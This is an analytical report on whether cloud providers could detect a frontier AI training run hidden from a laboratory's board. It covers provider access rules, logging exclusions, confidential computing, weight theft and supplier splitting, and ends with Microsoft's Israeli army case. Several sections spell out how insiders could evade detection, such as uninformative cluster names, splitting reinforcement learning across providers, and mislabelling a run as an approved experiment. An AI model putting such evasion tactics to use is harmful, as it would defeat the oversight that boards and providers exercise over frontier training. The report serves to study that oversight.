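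AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last revised its standard customer agreement in June 2026. In it, "Your Content" means the software, data, text and images that a customer transfers to AWS, and any computational results the customer derives from them. This clearly includes training code and training data, and it also includes a model's weights, because a training run computes them from the data. AWS may access or use this content only as needed to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Names, user names, email addresses and billing details are "Account Information", which AWS handles under its privacy notice.

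Suppose an AWS manager suspects that a laboratory's executives are hiding a run from their board. The manager would probably breach the agreement by opening the laboratory's files, because Amazon can keep the machines running without reading the code and no government has ordered it to look. If a government did issue an order, AWS would normally have to notify the customer. It can do this by emailing the address on the account, where someone involved in hiding the run might read the notice.

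The largest customers negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms are only a rough guide to what Amazon and Anthropic have agreed. Microsoft's position with OpenAI is different because its licence entitles it to the weights of many OpenAI models.

Google Cloud distinguishes Customer Data from Service Data, which it collects or generates while running and supporting its services. Service Data includes account and payment details, settings, the names of resources, records of errors and performance, and messages to the support team. Google uses it to send bills, prevent outages, improve its cloud, and for "internal reporting and analysis" of its business. It may combine Service Data with information from its other products. Only employees, contractors and agents who need the data are supposed to have access. Google does not list helping its own AI researchers compete with customers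 as a purpose, but its rules on a laboratory's usage records are much looser than those on the laboratory's code.

Google Cloud keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days and payment records typically for at least five years. But Google's notice covers only personal information, so a cluster's power readings may fall under other rules.

Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* lists four categories: customer data, service-generated data, diagnostic data and professional services data. Service-generated data is everything Microsoft produces or derives by operating its online services. It includes logs of how people use Teams, its meeting software, which Microsoft studies to decide which data centres to enlarge. Professional services data includes files and software that customers send while Microsoft is helping them with a fault. If a laboratory's engineer attaches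 part of the training code to a support request, Microsoft's staff can read it without bypassing any barrier, because the customer gave it to them.

### Asking the customer first

Staff occasionally need to open a customer's data to fix a problem. Azure has a system for this called Customer Lockbox, which the customer has to switch on. Microsoft describes a typical case:

1. Someone at the customer opens a support request. A Microsoft engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and Microsoft's own records, which is usually enough.
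2. If that fails, the engineer asks an internal system for more access. The system considers who is asking and how much they want to open, and may require a manager's approval.
3. If the engineer needs to see customer data, Microsoft emails the people whom the customer has authorised to decide, such as the owner of the Azure subscription.
4. One of them approves or rejects the request. If nobody answers within four days, it expires. An approved engineer has access only for a stated period, and a log records the decision.

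Microsoft does not have to ask for the customer's approval through Lockbox during some emergencies, such as a major outage, or when it investigates a security or abuse incident. Lockbox also does not apply to legal demands, or to an engineer who sees data by accident, for instance while recording network traffic to find a fault.

If the insiders' hidden run fails and Microsoft asks to look at its files, the emailed request could be more dangerous to them than an engineer seeing the files. The request may go to several approvers at the laboratory, who can open the original support request and read its history, so an infrastructure manager outside the group might learn about the run. The insiders could avoid this by running the project under a subscription that only they own, but they would then need a story to explain why it had so many machines.

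Google has two comparable tools. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes a log that shows the customer what Google's employees did with its data, when and why, along with the employee's location and type of job. Google Cloud's *Supported services* includes both its TPU service and its ordinary virtual machines, so the log is available for the kind of machine on which a laboratory would train. However, Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* leave several kinds of access out of the log:

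| What happens | Does the log record it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer opens a customer's stored file to fix a fault | Yes |
| An engineer reads the name of a project, virtual machine or cluster | No |
| An engineer calculates an average across many customers' records | No |
| One of Google's standard automated programs processes the data | No |
| An engineer uses access that the customer granted through its own settings | No, but the customer's separate audit log does, if it is switched on |
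| An engineer opens data under a legal order that Google may not disclose | No |

Google's staff can read the name of a laboratory's cluster without leaving a log entry. A name that described the hidden model would reveal the project, so the insiders would have to choose an uninformative one.

The other tool, Access Approval, lets the customer decide on requests before Google's staff open anything. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* mentions an exception for urgent outages, when the system may approve a request automatically and mark it as such. This exception does not apply to customers with certain European or sovereign-cloud arrangements. Google gives four reasons its employees may need customer data: a request for support, an outage or failed tool, a legal demand from a third party, and a review that Google itself starts. The last is the broadest, but it presumably concerns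 threats to the cloud, such as fraud or abuse, rather than disputes inside a customer's company.

A laboratory can use these logs to catch a provider that snoops. But the provider's own software produces the logs, so the laboratory has to trust that software, which a dishonest provider could try to change.

### Servers that staff cannot log in to

On a conventional server, an administrator with the highest privileges can read nearly everything. Amazon Web Services has tried to eliminate this role. Since 2017, it has built its rented servers around the Nitro System, which moves storage, networking and much of the management of virtual machines onto separate, purpose-built hardware. The management software left on the main processor is a very small hypervisor, which divides one physical server among several virtual machines.

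AWS says that nobody can log in to these servers, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or open its encrypted storage. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, which the system checks and logs, and none returns customer data. AWS describes this as a technical restriction that even its most privileged operators cannot bypass, whereas Lockbox and Access Approval depend on someone granting or refusing permission.

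AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group to check these promises. The firm reviewed the system's architecture at the end of 2022, focusing on specific claims AWS had made (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The review is useful evidence that the design does what AWS describes. But AWS paid for it, and a design review cannot establish that AWS has built every server accordingly or that nobody has altered one since.

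Nitro would prevent a curious Amazon technician from reading the code of a hidden run, though not from seeing that the servers were busy.

### Confidential computing

Encryption ordinarily protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with it. During a training run, the weights may therefore sit in readable form in memory for weeks. Confidential computing aims to protect them there as well. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

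1. The processor sets aside memory for a protected virtual machine. It blocks all other software from reading that memory, including the provider's hypervisor. This is isolation.
2. The processor encrypts data as it leaves the chip for memory and decrypts it when it returns. Someone who copies the memory gets only scrambled numbers. This is encryption in use.
3. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one instruction changes. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key inside the chip. This is attestation.
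4. The laboratory checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. If they match, it sends the key that unlocks the weights and data.

If the provider had added a program to copy the weights, the hash would be different and the laboratory would withhold the key.

The laboratory still has to trust the company that made the chip. When it rents Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, it relies on Nvidia and the maker of the main processor to keep Microsoft from seeing its work. When it rents TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon, the cloud provider also designed the accelerator, so confidential computing protects the laboratory better from a dishonest technician than from the provider itself.

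Physical attacks are a more immediate weakness. Chip makers generally do not promise that their protections will withstand sophisticated ones. In 2025, researchers broke the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to the hardware. Such an attack requires physical access to the machines, which a cloud provider's staff have.

### Which accelerators have it

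Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. In a large training run, the links between chips also need protection, because an eavesdropper could otherwise read the results that the chips exchange. The H100 does not encrypt the fast links between GPUs in a server, but Nvidia added this encryption in its next generation, Blackwell. In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and said that confidential computing would cover the whole rack.

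The hidden run on 20,000 accelerators would need 278 such racks. Traffic between them would travel over the data centre's network, and the laboratory would have to encrypt it separately, which would reduce speed somewhat. Confidential training at this scale therefore looks feasible with the newest Nvidia hardware, but it is unclear whether any laboratory has done it for a frontier model.

The protection on other accelerators is less well documented publicly. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that uses TPUs to answer users' requests in a protected environment, but it has published few details of how the chips provide that protection. Amazon relies largely on Nitro to protect work on Trainium. Anthropic trains on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, so the protection of its work probably varies by supplier.

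Even perfect confidential computing would leave the provider with the telemetry it collects outside the protected machine.

### Could a provider's staff take the weights?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a laboratory can protect its weights only as well as its cloud providers do. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version then in force promised that models above a certain capability level would be "highly protected" against most attackers who tried to steal the weights, including corporate espionage teams.

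Habryka pointed out that Amazon and Google offered Claude from data centres in many regions, and Microsoft had just started to. Copies of the weights were therefore on a great many machines that Anthropic did not own. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he argued, a team there could alter the records of who had entered a building, or direct a new copy of Claude to a machine it had prepared. With unlimited physical access, the team could then read the weights from memory.

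Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He compared this to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite the enormous consequences of being caught. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak thought this absurd. He replied that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that the chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its own American customers was about zero.

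Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario. A May 2025 revision had excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

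The two sides then argued about whether an Amazon data-centre manager could be an "insider" at Anthropic. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it. He guessed that anyone else who could log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not confident.

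One participant consulted *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, to find out whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. The third of the report's five security levels is partly meant to reduce threats from insiders, "e.g., company employees". The "e.g." leaves room for people at a supplier, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees in connection with insiders, so its usage does not settle the question. The report does recommend confidential computing to protect weights while they are in use, which would help against a supplier's staff whether or not they count as insiders.

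Another participant defended the providers' technology, writing that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read the data on it, and quoted NCC Group's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". Habryka answered that attackers with unrestricted access to hardware have often succeeded. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what a data centre would need for confidential inference, and took it as a sign that existing data centres did not yet meet the standard. The paper is some evidence of that, but a company can describe a better system without admitting that data is easy to steal from its present one.

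Amazon built Nitro to stop its own employees, including very senior engineers, from reading customers' data with Amazon's tools. Habryka was worried that Amazon as a company, which controls the building, the hardware and the records, might decide to defeat its own system. Even if Nitro works exactly as Amazon says, it might not stop the company from doing that.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals for security and other areas, which it calls "not hard commitments". Whether the company broke its earlier promise matters less now, but the weights are still on other companies' machines.

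The dispute concerned models that Anthropic was already selling. A secret model might exist on only one cluster, so thieves would have fewer machines to attack, but they would have to know it was there. If Habryka is right about the technology, a provider's executives could probably obtain a secret model once they decided to look for it. None of the participants suggested that a provider's ordinary staff would find one by chance.

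### What a laboratory gives up by keeping the provider out

A laboratory has strong reasons to keep its code, data and weights from cloud providers that compete with it. But a provider that cannot read them cannot check what the laboratory has told it about a run.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave a reason to prefer weak security, writing that "bad cybersecurity is the poor man's auditing agreement". The participant argued that if a laboratory develops a dangerous model in secret, others can steal the weights and find out how dangerous it is, but called this a terrible solution. It would be worse for a secret project, because the thief could not warn the board without admitting to a crime and would also have a copy of the model.

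The barriers probably reduce outside awareness less than one might expect. Even if Microsoft's engineers could read everything on OpenAI's clusters, they would need a reason to read the files of one job among thousands, and the files might not show whether the directors had approved it. The barriers are more likely to prevent accidental discoveries. Without good encryption, an engineer repairing a storage system might notice a folder full of descriptions of software flaws and mention it to a colleague who had heard that the machines were serving customers.

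Confidential computing can also shut out the laboratory's own staff. The protected machine releases nothing to its administrators, who might be the laboratory's infrastructure team rather than the provider. Insiders who held the keys could stop their colleagues from examining the job and describe this as a precaution against theft, which hardly anyone in a company that takes security seriously would object to.

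### Proving selected facts

Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that, with more research and development, providers could offer confidential computing that lets customers prove facts about a workload to outsiders without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove what type of data it used for training or whether it had run a particular safety test on the model.

The amount of computing is a simpler example. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

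operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 400 billion weights that trained on 10 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

A small program inside the protected machines could count the tokens, calculate the size of the hidden six-week run and report only the total. The hardware would sign the report along with the program's hash. A director or regulator could then check how large the run was without learning the model's design or seeing any of its data.

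This works only if somebody knows that the hash belongs to a program that counts accurately. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the source code and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program with the same hash. A laboratory would not want to publish its training software, but it could publish the small counting program and let an auditor inspect how the two interact.

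Companies have built parts of this for inference. Apple, Meta and Google run services that process users' requests in protected environments and use attestation to identify the software that handles them. At the end of 2025 the proof was still incomplete, because neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds and Google had not published its source code. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's service for WhatsApp, it rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because outsiders could not detect a back door hidden in the software.

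A signed total for a training run would go considerably further than these services. It would have to combine the work of thousands of accelerators into one count and handle crashes, restarts and work that the run later discards. The necessary hardware is becoming available, but there is no public sign that any leading laboratory routinely gives such a total to its provider or its directors.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A laboratory could submit faultless reports for its approved runs and leave out the secret one. The provider could help reveal the omission without reading any content, because it knows how many accelerators the laboratory has. If the laboratory had reserved 200,000 and submitted reports for 180,000, the insiders would have to produce a signed total for the secret run or explain why the other 20,000 accelerators had none.

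## How spreading work over several suppliers divides the picture

Amazon can count the accelerators it rents to Anthropic, but it has no record of the ones Anthropic rents from Google or SpaceX. A supplier can check what a laboratory tells it only against the machines it rents to that laboratory.

### Who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic

No public source breaks down either laboratory's computing by supplier for late 2026. These estimates come from spending, electricity use and signed contracts, so they are rough and do not add up to 100%.

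| Laboratory | Supplier | Best available estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Most computing spending in 2025, perhaps around half in 2026 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | 3% to 10% of computing spending in early 2026 |
| OpenAI | Oracle, Google, Amazon | No usable figures |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least about half of capacity at the end of 2025, probably less now |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | About half of computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, perhaps a third of the computing |
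| Anthropic | Google | No separate figure, but Google and Amazon together account for about three quarters of newly signed capacity |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | About 7% of newly signed capacity |

Microsoft probably received more than half of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts that spending at $16.3 billion and names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17 billion, close to half of its $34 billion in costs, but some of that was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. Those sales totalled $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Microsoft's share of them would have to be nearly $9 billion for its part of the cloud spending to fall below half, which is hard to believe.

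OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June and is presumably rising, so it is plausible that Microsoft receives around half of OpenAI's computing spending.

CoreWeave earned about $400 million in the first quarter of 2026 from a customer that Epoch AI identifies as almost certainly OpenAI. Its largest customer, which accounted for 45% of revenue, was almost certainly Microsoft. If Microsoft provides OpenAI with some of the machines it rents from CoreWeave, CoreWeave has the records for those machines, but OpenAI is Microsoft's customer.

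Anthropic's computing is spread more widely. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about 52% of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electricity, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. The company also rented Nvidia chips from Amazon.

SpaceX became a major supplier in May 2026. If it sold Anthropic all of the more expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, it received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter. If that computing cost twice the usual price, SpaceX supplied about a third of Anthropic's computing.

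The Information has counted deals since October 2025 for at least 14.8 gigawatts of future capacity, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amazon and Google account for 11 gigawatts of this and Microsoft for about one. The smaller suppliers include Lambda and Nscale, which rent out Nvidia chips.

Even this list is incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, which disclosed the deal in its own filings. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

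### Sites the laboratories control

Both laboratories are taking more direct control of buildings, though other companies still own nearly everything inside them. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is about five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. At another planned site, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*).

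Anthropic has a $50 billion project with the data-centre company Fluidstack in Texas and New York, and a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf will deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028, so Anthropic could not use it for a hidden run today.

Some of the chips Anthropic uses belong to a company that exists mainly to finance them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Its lenders will want to know whether Anthropic pays the rent, but they have no obvious need for engineers who watch what the chips do. The chips' legal owner may therefore know less about how they are used than the technicians who maintain them.

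### When Microsoft supplied everything

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and Microsoft was its exclusive provider. If OpenAI moved work from one site to another, Microsoft's records would show use falling at the first and rising at the second. Microsoft could also compare OpenAI's total use with what OpenAI said it needed. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily do this now.

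A hidden run on 20,000 H100s would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's computing in 2023. By the end of 2025, when the total had reached about 1.7 million, it would have taken little more than 1%. Growth alone has made a run of that size much easier to overlook.

When a laboratory divides its work among suppliers, each supplier knows less about the whole laboratory, but a job of a given size takes up a larger share of the computing that supplier provides. If Microsoft supplied half of the 1.7 million, the run would take more than 2% of Microsoft's part.

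### Laboratories inside companies that own the machines

Google trains its Gemini models on its own machines, so no separate company has bills and machine records to check against Google DeepMind's account. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind could use about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly under half of Google's working AI chips, though the share could have been from a third to two thirds. Google's cloud customers and its other products, such as search and advertising, used the rest.

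Google's infrastructure staff may see more of DeepMind's computing work than Amazon sees of Anthropic's. DeepMind and the infrastructure staff belong to the same company, and the contracts that keep a cloud provider out of its customer's files do not apply between them. If a few people at DeepMind hid a run from Google's management, the infrastructure staff could act as a fairly independent check.

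They would be a much weaker check if Google's top executives were hiding the run from the board of Alphabet, its parent, because those executives could tell both teams to keep quiet. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, cannot give orders to an Amazon technician. Alphabet's public accounts would be little help because they combine most of the shared AI research costs with legal, personnel and philanthropic costs in one item, which came to $16.8 billion in 2025.

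Google buys some of its computing from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google could be using those machines for its own models or for its cloud customers.

SpaceX is both a laboratory and a supplier. According to its May share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), its Grok 5 model was training at the Colossus II data centre, where Anthropic was also renting capacity. SpaceX therefore has staff who know from their own work what a frontier training run looks like.

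### New work or moved work

Suppose 50,000 of Amazon's chips switch from serving Claude's users to a training run. Anthropic may have started a new project, or it may have planned the run for Google's machines, found them busy, and moved some of Claude's users to SpaceX to make room at Amazon. Amazon would see the same power and network readings in both cases.

To tell these cases apart, Amazon would need to know what had changed at Google and SpaceX. But both companies compete with Amazon and have to protect their customer's information.

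Such moves are probably routine, because Anthropic's software for distributing workloads covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, as Forlini reports. Moving a half-finished training run to a different kind of chip would be difficult, because engineers write some of the code for one specific kind, but moving inference to make room is easier.

The people who operate this software can see all the suppliers at once. Insiders planning a secret project would need to recruit one of these operators or give them a convincing false description of the job.

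A provider knows what some of the machines are doing, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own platforms, where they can see customers' requests arriving. Epoch AI estimates that serving these customers used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and the share has probably grown since. For the other machines, the provider relies on telemetry and on what Anthropic tells it.

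Anthropic's public filings give suppliers a rough idea of the total, but only in dollars and for whole quarters. If Amazon's planners read that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, they could work out Amazon's share of the spending, but not how many runs the money paid for.

### An illustrative run on 50,000 chips

Take an imaginary laboratory that has reserved one million H100-class chips, 400,000 of them from one provider. Insiders use 50,000 of that provider's chips for 90 days, at 35% utilisation, and enter the run in the internal schedule as an approved experiment. By the formula used earlier, the run performs:

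50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than five times the size of the six-week run on 20,000 chips. It occupies 5% of the laboratory's chips and 12.5% of its allocation from the provider. If the laboratory uses half of that allocation for research, the run takes a quarter of the research chips, so it may well be one of the largest jobs the provider hosts for the laboratory.

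The bill would not change, because the laboratory has already agreed to pay for the chips. The run uses 108 million accelerator-hours, worth about $143 million at the assumed reserved price of $1.32 an hour.

Telemetry would show more. At full power, 50,000 H100s draw about 73 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for servers and related equipment. If the chips had been idle before the run, the provider would see a large rise in electricity use. During a shortage, they would probably have been busy with experiments, so electricity use would hardly change. But the network traffic would change, because one group of 50,000 chips, kept together for three months, would replace thousands of small groups. A provider that analysed the traffic could find the run and estimate its size.

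The run would also generate support requests. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, it would be interrupted about 2,100 times, or roughly 24 times a day. Software would handle nearly all of these interruptions. Meta reported three that needed significant manual work, which scales to about 15 here, though that estimate is very uncertain. Each of those could lead to a conversation between engineers about what the job was doing.

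The laboratory's capacity forecast would probably leave out the run, but its planners would find they were 50,000 chips short and might order more. A laboratory whose computing grows fourfold a year adds 5% in about 13 days, so the extra order would look like a small error in the forecast. The planners might also place the order with a second provider. The first provider would then have the records of the run, the second would have the order, and neither would have a reason to connect them.

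A director who wanted a list of the largest jobs would have to ask the provider that runs them. Neither the supplier of the other 600,000 chips nor the supplier with the best records could list any of those jobs.

### A run that fills a site

If the insiders wanted 250,000 chips instead of 50,000, few sites would have enough. SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents in full, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana at about 470,000 at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's total was about 1.2 million.

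At Colossus 1, such a run would take up five sixths of the site. SpaceX would see one job replace most of the other work. Swings in the job's power draw would affect the whole site unless the operators smoothed them. SpaceX would almost certainly notice the run, but it would probably assume that Anthropic was training its next flagship model.

Colleagues at the imaginary laboratory would also notice, because a quarter of its million chips would be unavailable to them for months. The insiders could no longer hide that a large run existed, so they would have to lie about its purpose, perhaps by telling the company that it was the next public model and changing the training data. The provider could not detect that lie from its machine records.

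### A run that needs new machines

If no existing site has room, the insiders need someone to build one. Their first problem is that the machines may arrive a year or more after the order, and by then the project could have leaked or fallen behind.

An order for new capacity also creates documents that many people read. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These commitments appear in its prospectus, and other companies rely on them to finance the equipment. A board would normally hear about a lease large enough for a frontier run.

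But none of these people need to know which model will run there first. The insiders could get the board to approve the site for Claude's users and then use it for the secret project during its first three months. This has an advantage over borrowing busy machines, because no team loses chips it already had. Colleagues would believe the site was late. The provider would know it had delivered on time, so someone at the laboratory could expose the project just by asking the provider about the delay.

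Smaller sites offer less room for this. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies have been looking for facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts while larger ones are under construction. By Epoch AI's power figures, 30 megawatts could run about 20,000 H100s, or newer Nvidia chips equivalent to about 36,000 H100s. The six-week run would just about fit, but the run on 50,000 would not.

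### A run on the laboratory's own machines

A laboratory that owned its chips and ran its own building could train models without a cloud provider billing it or collecting telemetry. The electricity company would know how much power the site used, and the chip maker would know what it had sold, but neither would normally know what the laboratory was training.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to own enough computing hardware for a frontier run. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Parekh's rule of thumb is that AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so even if Anthropic had spent the whole sum on computing, it would have bought at most about 10 megawatts. That is enough to run newer chips equivalent to some 12,000 H100s, a quarter of what the illustrative run needs.

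Leased sites will matter sooner. At the Anthropic Direct sites, the partners' technicians may know that the chips are busy and which ones have failed, but Anthropic keeps the software and most of the readings.

### More people with a fragment

A laboratory with ten suppliers has ten sets of technicians, planners and account managers who each know something about its work. This makes a secret project harder to hide if it involves several suppliers. If the whole project runs with one supplier, having the other nine makes little difference, because their technicians have nothing unusual to see.

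Insiders could try to split a run among several providers so that each hosts only a modest job. This would be difficult for ordinary training, because the accelerators have to exchange results constantly. Engineers can link separate sites, but only with very fast connections. Setting these up would involve the providers' network staff and make the project more conspicuous.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide than ordinary training because it requires much less constant traffic between providers. One provider's machines could generate the model's attempts at its tasks and send them to a second provider's machines, which would update the weights and send back new versions of the model. The first provider would see inference with few outside users, and the second would see a training job much smaller than the whole project.

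However many suppliers a laboratory has, only a few of them could host a very large run of the ordinary kind. A director of Anthropic looking for a run on 250,000 chips might need to ask only Amazon, Google and SpaceX, but to look for one on 20,000 chips the director would have to ask almost every supplier, perhaps including some not named in the prospectus.

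## Cases in which a provider did or did not know

Nobody has publicly documented a case of a cloud provider exposing a training run that a laboratory's insiders had hidden. Providers may not notice such runs, they may notice and keep quiet, or there may have been none. The nearest evidence comes from two contracts with the Israeli government and from a test of an OpenAI model in India. In each case, some people at a provider knew, or could have known, something that others with a strong interest in it did not know.

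### Unit 8200 on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In August 2025, The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Their joint investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

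The project began with a meeting at Microsoft's headquarters in late 2021, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the calls of millions of people, but his own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands of suspects. He won the support of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for a separate area within Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build it, and one internal document described their contact as daily.

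Microsoft's sales records revealed a good deal about the Israeli army's work. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, published that January, drew on records that named dozens of units buying Azure services. Translation made up about half of the AI services the Defense Ministry used in the first year of the war in Gaza, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry also bought a speech-to-text tool. But the records did not show what each unit did with these services.

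Associated Press reporters also reviewed internal Microsoft data. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that the army's stored data had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and that its use of AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the prewar level. +972 put the increase at 64 times, probably because it used a different baseline. The data also linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, a later Associated Press story republished by Value The Markets.

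Microsoft thus knew from its ordinary accounts how much capacity the army used and for what type of work, which are the first two levels of knowledge. It sells translation and transcription as separate products, so an invoice for them gives a fair idea of what the customer is doing. An invoice for an AI laboratory that rents accelerators and writes its own software is much less informative.

### What the engineers knew

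The Defense Ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft between October 2023 and June 2024, equivalent to about a dozen engineers working full-time. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's developers were so embedded in Unit 8200 that he thought of them almost as soldiers. He said that before the war, Azure staff had come to an army base to discuss building a system on the company's cloud for monitoring Palestinians.

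According to another intelligence source, nobody was officially supposed to tell the executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the project was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The executives knew that the unit had run out of space on its own servers and that the files were audio. From these two facts and the customer's identity, they could reach the third level, what the customer was building.

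This is an intelligence source's view of what other people must have understood. The leaked documents, as +972 Magazine describes them, do not appear to state any purpose for the project beyond deepening the partnership. Still, the officer's account of the meetings at the base suggests that at least some Microsoft staff knew what the project was for.

Microsoft's head office gave a very different account. A spokesperson said that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, that the company's work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Microsoft had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. Summaries of the meeting do not mention Palestinians, which is consistent with Microsoft not having known about the surveillance. But according to The Guardian, the unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure,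 including secret and top secret material. So even if Nadella did not know what the files contained, people at Microsoft knew that the unit wanted to store an enormous amount of intelligence there.

According to Microsoft, its leadership knew who the customer was and roughly how much it wanted to store, but not what the storage was for. A provider's executives could easily be in the same position with a laboratory, since they negotiate with its chief executive and see the size of the contract.

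### Two reviews of the same customer

In May 2025, after the first press reports and protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. For this review, the company and an outside firm it hired had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other providers' clouds.

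That finding reportedly rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. According to Arab News's summary of The Guardian's reporting, senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt those assurances by August. The Guardian identified several employees in Israel who managed projects with Unit 8200 and had posted online that they had served in it or were reservists. Executives wondered whether some of them were more loyal to the army than to Microsoft. No published evidence shows that any particular employee hid anything.

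On 15 August, nine days after the main article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. They searched Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft's commitments to its customers rule that out in this kind of investigation.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, along with the storage and AI services they included.

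Microsoft could do this without proving what was on every recording, because its standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and its own records matched parts of a detailed public allegation of such use. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. The army had denied that Microsoft was helping it to store or process data, or ever had, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its records.

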